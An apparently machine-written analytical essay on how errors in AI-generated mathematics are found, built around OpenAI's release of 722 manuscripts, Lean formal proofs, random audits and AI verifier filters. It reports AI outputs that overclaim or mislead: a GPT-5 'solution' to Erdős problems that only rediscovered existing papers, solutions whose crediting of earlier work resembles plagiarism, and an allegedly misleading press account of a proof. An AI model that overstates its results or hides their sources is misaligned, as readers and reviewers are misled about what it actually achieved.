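The largest real trial of the proposal so far began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts on the code-sharing site GitHub. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families, which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time.

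OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended. The company revised 14 more. Infobae (2026), an Argentine news site, lists the changes as repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and one outdated citation.

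OpenAI withdrew 0.4% of the manuscripts and changed 2.4% in some way. It is hard to infer the error rate from these figures without knowing how many manuscripts anyone has checked.

Infobae later reported that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof in Lean, which a computer has checked. If each family has one main result, that is roughly 156 with a formal proof and 216 without. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious, in some of the proofs that have no Lean version.

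Nobody seems to have published a count of how many manuscripts an outside expert has read, but individual accounts suggest the share is small. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts, 4% of the total, that touched on his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the list of abstracts, which is about 40 pages long. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Even when an expert has looked at a manuscript, they may not have checked its proof.

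Later press accounts, such as Mint's, still give the 7 October figures of three withdrawn and 14 revised. If the count has stopped rising, there may be few errors left, or few people still looking for them.

One small study points to the second explanation. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran an AI checker on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in an area of mathematics. The checker found non-trivial mistakes in all 11, which human experts confirmed, though the main conclusions survived revision. The 11 were not a random sample, and they may not belong to the October release, because the paper's reference list shows that the team was already at work in late September. Still, finding mistakes in 11 out of 11 closely checked preprints is very different from 17 out of 722.

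### Did use expose the errors, or attention?

On a favourable reading, the release shows that correction can be fast. The sign error was public for less than a day, whereas the error in Roos's theorem lasted 41 years. OpenAI also records corrections as new versions and keeps the earlier ones public, so readers can see what changed, which they often can't with journal articles.

An earlier case also fits this reading. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, objected right away. "Open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. OpenAI's researchers admitted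 the mistake and deleted most of the posts.

But both cases had an audience that ordinary research doesn't get. Newspapers in several countries covered the October release, and the heads of rival laboratories commented on the claim about Erdős. Bloom also only had to recognise a misreading of his own website, not check a proof. If a thousand AI-written papers appeared in different places, with no company's reputation at stake, few would have a reader so well placed to notice an error.

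Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, writes that the withdrawals came after experts detected a significant error. Both could be true if the experts were working for the company. Neither account describes someone who relied on a manuscript, ran into a problem and traced it to its source. The two dependent papers were part of the same release, so they don't count as outside use.

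The case is therefore weak evidence that downstream use can be relied on to catch errors, but decent evidence that a producer who keeps checking after publication can fix them quickly. It would have been better evidence if OpenAI had found the error before publishing.

Newer results also presumably draw readers away from the less famous manuscripts in the October batch. Hindustan Times reports that on 26 October, 20 days after the release, OpenAI announced three more major results, including a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics.

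Some potential readers have also decided not to take part. The Indian Express article *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics, which has about 750 members, asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Its members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on its results, which may bring in other readers.

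### What may differ when AI writes the research

A system that attempts thousands of problems can produce a large share of false results even if it rarely makes a convincing mistake. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a model correctly solves 340 and writes a plausible but false proof for 5% of the other 3,660, which is 183. If the company published everything, 35% of its 523 claims would be wrong. An internal check that removed 80% of the false proofs would leave 37 among 377 claims, or about 10%. The published error rate therefore depends heavily on the company's filter, which outsiders can't judge from the published results alone. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes the 722 manuscripts as those OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. Sutherland wants OpenAI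 to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

Anyone can already generate such claims cheaply. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics preprints and gave OpenAI's GPT models up to three attempts at them. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 of the conjectures and proofs of 55, or 62.5% in total. A first attempt typically cost $0.97, a second $0.41 and a third $1.71. Jenne and colleagues did not try to have experts check the answers, which would have cost far more.

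A fresh copy of each model reviewed the answers that model had written, and 84% passed. A copy may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the answer, so 84% is not an estimate of how many answers are right. All 17 answers from the third attempt passed, which could mean that the stronger model used there made no mistakes or that its copy failed to detect them.

Often nobody has understood an AI-written proof before it appears. A mathematician who spends months on an argument usually tries examples and explains it to colleagues, which exposes some errors. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one AI agent. Sutherland advises treating this claim as unverified until other people can use the model. If it is true, many of the manuscripts may have had no close human reader.

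Poor writing makes later reading less likely too. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile had a better impression of how the manuscripts he looked at cited other people's work. Several mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of the questions itself, because the questions are so specific. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If a theorem answers a question no person had asked, fewer people will probably use it and run into its errors.

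One model can also make the same mistake many times. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) examined eight proofs that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three research questions. All eight were wrong, and each relied on an important claim that the model had not justified. On one question, the model gave the same wrong answer in all three runs. In one of those runs, it called the false claim that the question was designed to test "a fundamental result" of the field. None of the eight proofs contained a confirmed invented reference, so software that checks citations would not have caught the errors.

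This is a tiny study of an older and weaker model, and Banerjee and Bhattacharjee acknowledge that the pattern may not carry over to stronger ones. But it shows how users can miss an error. A later author, human or AI, who reads only that a claim is a fundamental result has no citation to look up and no argument to check. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also built a tool that looks for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and uses another model to judge whether the claim needs support. All five claims it flagged were real problems, but it caught a problem in only four of the eight proofs.

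When a mistake is repeated across papers, discovering it once can lead to several corrections. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over one sign error because somebody had worked out which ones depended on it. The Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised to see an error spread between manuscripts, and that OpenAI should have announced the formally verified ones first. An error is easy to trace within one repository but much harder to trace once other people's papers rely on it.

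AI also makes follow-up work cheap and fast, and follow-up work can inherit errors. Suppose each new paper relies on the one before it and has a 5% chance of adding a mistake of its own. A chain of ten papers then has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of containing at least one mistake, but a reviewer who read any one paper and trusted its references would find a problem only 5% of the time. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that every mistake invalidates everything that follows. But when a follow-up paper costs a few dollars and takes a few hours, a chain can reach ten papers before an expert has read the first.

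Other groups have already taken up a result at close to this speed. OpenAI initially kept secret its 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically well defined. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code, and *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, reports that within hours other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations of the proof.

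### Faster reuse and machine checking

Defenders of the proposal can argue that if AI shortens the time between a result and its first use, errors should come to light sooner. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims that the company's May 2026 disproof of an Erdős conjecture about distances between points has already inspired further work in mathematics and computer science. In the earlier calculation, raising the yearly chance of discovery from 1% to 10% would raise the share of errors found in ten years from 10% to 65%.

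Whether faster reuse has this effect depends on the kind of reuse. A researcher who wants to improve a construction has to understand it and will probably notice if it doesn't work. An agent that takes a theorem's statement as given and derives consequences from it tests almost nothing, because a false theorem makes proofs easier, as the invented lemma about primes did. The groups that wrote explanations of the Yang–Mills proof started from code that Lean had already accepted, so they were not testing its logic either. A tenfold increase in reuse could therefore bring ten times as many tests, or it could just increase tenfold the number of papers that might inherit an error.

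AI can also check papers directly. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used it to find the five errors in mathematics papers mentioned earlier, and confirmed each one himself. One was in his own 2023 paper, where he had long doubted a calculation. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that a proof in the paper had described certain sets incorrectly.

Five out of a few dozen papers is more than 10%, and nobody using these papers seems to have corrected the errors publicly. Castillo-Ramirez writes that mathematicians are used to such mistakes, and that the corrections are usually passed on only as folklore within the community. His results therefore support using automated checkers rather than waiting for later use to expose errors. The sample is small, he chose the papers himself, and he cannot know how many mistakes the AI missed.

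Formal proof is the strongest reply because it doesn't depend on anyone using the result. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, which he says would be too long for anyone to check if printed. Hindustan Times reports that a day after the announcement, the non-profit that develops Lean had run the code through its checker and expressed full confidence in the proof, so no expert had to spend years reading it first.

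When only some results have formal proofs, it is easy to underestimate the risk of error in the rest. Suppose that 420 of the 1,000 results in the earlier example have formal proofs, about the share in OpenAI's release. If errors found while writing those proofs were repaired, 20% of the other 580 results, or 116, are wrong. But formal proofs may exist mainly for results that were right to begin with, because nobody can complete a formal proof of a false statement. In that case all 200 errors are among the other 580 results, and 34% of them are wrong. Anyone judging the 58% of OpenAI's main results that have no formal proof would need to know whether the company tried to formalise them and failed.

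A formal proof can also prove the wrong statement, and catching this still requires an expert reader. For the Navier–Stokes equations, the Lean code and the paper don't match. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. For Yang–Mills theory, the dispute is over what the proof establishes. The official statement of the prize problem excludes one weak kind of existence proof unless other techniques also establish properties of the resulting theory. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that OpenAI produced the excluded kind, and that its press release therefore misled readers. If so, a physicist who relied on the press release would be wrong even though the code is correct.

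Jenne and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. Some of the models' counterexamples were trivial objects, such as a graph with a single point, which whoever posed the conjecture had almost certainly meant to exclude. The logic may be correct, and the conjecture as printed is false, but recording it as refuted would mislead later readers.

AI-written studies in psychology or medicine would not have even this much protection, since a formal proof can't check a measurement.

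### Checking a random sample

Instead of waiting for downstream use to expose errors, experts can audit a random sample of results, whether or not anyone uses them. Suppose they audit 100 of the 1,000 results with a 20% error rate and catch 80% of the errors in that sample.

1. The sample contains about 20 wrong results, and the experts find 16.
2. Dividing 16% by the detection rate of 80% gives an estimated error rate of 20%.
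3. The standard error of the 16% is √(0.16 × 0.84 ÷ 100), or 3.7 percentage points. Dividing by 0.8 gives 4.6 points for the estimated error rate.
4. The 95% margin is about twice that, or 9 points, so the audit puts the error rate between 11% and 29%.

| | Waiting for use | Random audit |
|---|---|---|
| Results tested | 50, which users chose | 100, chosen by chance |
| Chance that a test exposes an error | 50% | 80% |
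| Errors found | 5 | 16 |
| What the count supports | There are at least five errors | Between 11% and 29% of results are wrong |

The audit's random selection matters as much as its extra work. If experts tested only 50 results, as users did, and caught only half of the errors, they would still expect to find five. Because the sample was random, they could estimate the error rate at 20%, with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Five errors that turned up in use would not support even that imprecise estimate.

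An audit's estimate depends on knowing what share of errors the auditors catch. If they catch 60% but believe they catch 80%, they will find 12 errors and report a rate of 15%. Organisers can measure the detection rate by planting known errors in some of the papers, although planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. False alarms raise the estimate. If the auditors wrongly flag 5% of the 80 sound papers, they will report 20 errors instead of 16 and a rate of 25%. Organisers would also have to decide what counts as an error, since the slips in the 11 OpenAI preprints are very different from the sign error that sank three manuscripts.

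The audit also corrects few errors by itself, leaving 184 of the 200 in place. It helps people judge how much to trust the other 900 results and whether further checks are worth paying for.

For OpenAI's release, an audit of 100 of the 372 families would estimate the share with errors to within about 8 percentage points, on the same assumptions, because the sample would be more than a quarter of the whole. If a careful check took 40 hours, the audit would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of one expert's work. Reading all 722 manuscripts with the same care would take nearly 29,000 hours, or about 16 years. The company could also stratify the audit and sample more heavily from families without formal proofs.

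Jenne and colleagues came close to this design, drawing their 200 conjectures at random so that the results would not depend on selected breakthroughs. But their study lacks the expert verdicts, which are the expensive half of the design. They encourage others to extend the work, and having specialists grade a random 100 of the 125 proposed solutions would give the first trustworthy error rate for a sample of this kind.

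### Where to send the few available experts

Experts can't read everything, so it matters which results reach them. Nie and colleagues treat this as a filtering problem. A filter can discard a correct result, or it can pass a wrong one to an expert, who then wastes time on it. Discarding a rare correct result is the worse mistake when researchers are looking for discoveries, so Nie and colleagues set a low limit on the rate of that mistake, such as 5%, and then try to reject as many wrong results as possible.

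Their system, OSVerify, separates finding a possible error from judging it:

1. One model splits a proof into halves, and splits the halves again, so that it can look for errors both in the whole argument and in small pieces of it.
2. A second model takes each suspected error and decides whether it is real and, if so, serious enough to invalidate the proof. It repeats this judgement 16 times.
3. The system rejects the proof if the second model calls any one error serious often enough.

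Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with voting, in which one model judges the whole proof 16 times. They used weak models to imitate cases where the problems are too hard for the checker to solve. When both methods had the same limit on discarding correct proofs, OSVerify sent 46% fewer wrong proofs to human reviewers than voting did on average, and 57% fewer after further training.

The benefit depends on what share of results are correct. On a set of research-level proofs, with a 5% limit, voting with one of the weak models rejected 36% of the wrong proofs and OSVerify rejected 58%. The table applies those rates to 1,000 results.

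| Correct results among 1,000 | Filter | Correct results passed | Wrong results passed | Results an expert reads per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Voting | 95 | 577 | 7.1 |
| 100 | OSVerify | 95 | 378 | 5.0 |
| 800 | Voting | 760 | 128 | 1.2 |
| 800 | OSVerify | 760 | 84 | 1.1 |

With 800 correct results, as in the running example, the filter cuts the error rate among the results that pass from 20% to about 10%. It discards 116 wrong results and 40 correct ones. With only 100 correct results, an expert reading the proofs that pass would still read four wrong ones for every right one. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose each cut-off using the same proofs on which they measured performance. They also don't say how many false alarms the system raised on the 11 OpenAI preprints.

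The system found an error in a draft paper on the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed the error.

The best evidence on how well experts judge AI research when they already know the answer comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set research questions from their own work that they had answered but not yet published. They could compare an AI's argument with their own proof. In early 2026, the best public systems failed on nearly all of the first ten questions while writing long, confident proofs. Abouzaid, who set one of the questions, warned that a proof can look complete even when its steps, each correct on its own, do not fit together. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents the company's attempts at all ten, concedes that correctness in such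 specialised areas is hard to establish without expert review.

Jenne and colleagues summarise how four AI systems did on a second batch of ten problems. Experts gave at least one system a passing grade on seven or more of the problems, and in three the AI's argument differed from the known solution. Several solutions failed to credit earlier work so badly that the graders would have called it plagiarism in a human author. Counting a problem as solved when any one system passes is lenient, since it doesn't show how many attempts were wrong. Grading is also faster and more reliable when the answer is known than when the result is new, and most AI-generated research has no known answer to compare with.

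A filter that sends experts the results most likely to be correct suits someone looking for discoveries, but the experts' verdicts then cannot be used to estimate the error rate of the whole output. Someone with time for 100 expert reviews could use 70 on results the filter recommends and 30 on results chosen at random, including some the filter rejected. Thirty random checks would estimate a 20% error rate only to within about 16 points, but repeating them on each new batch would narrow the estimate and show whether a new model or a change in the filter had made the results less reliable.
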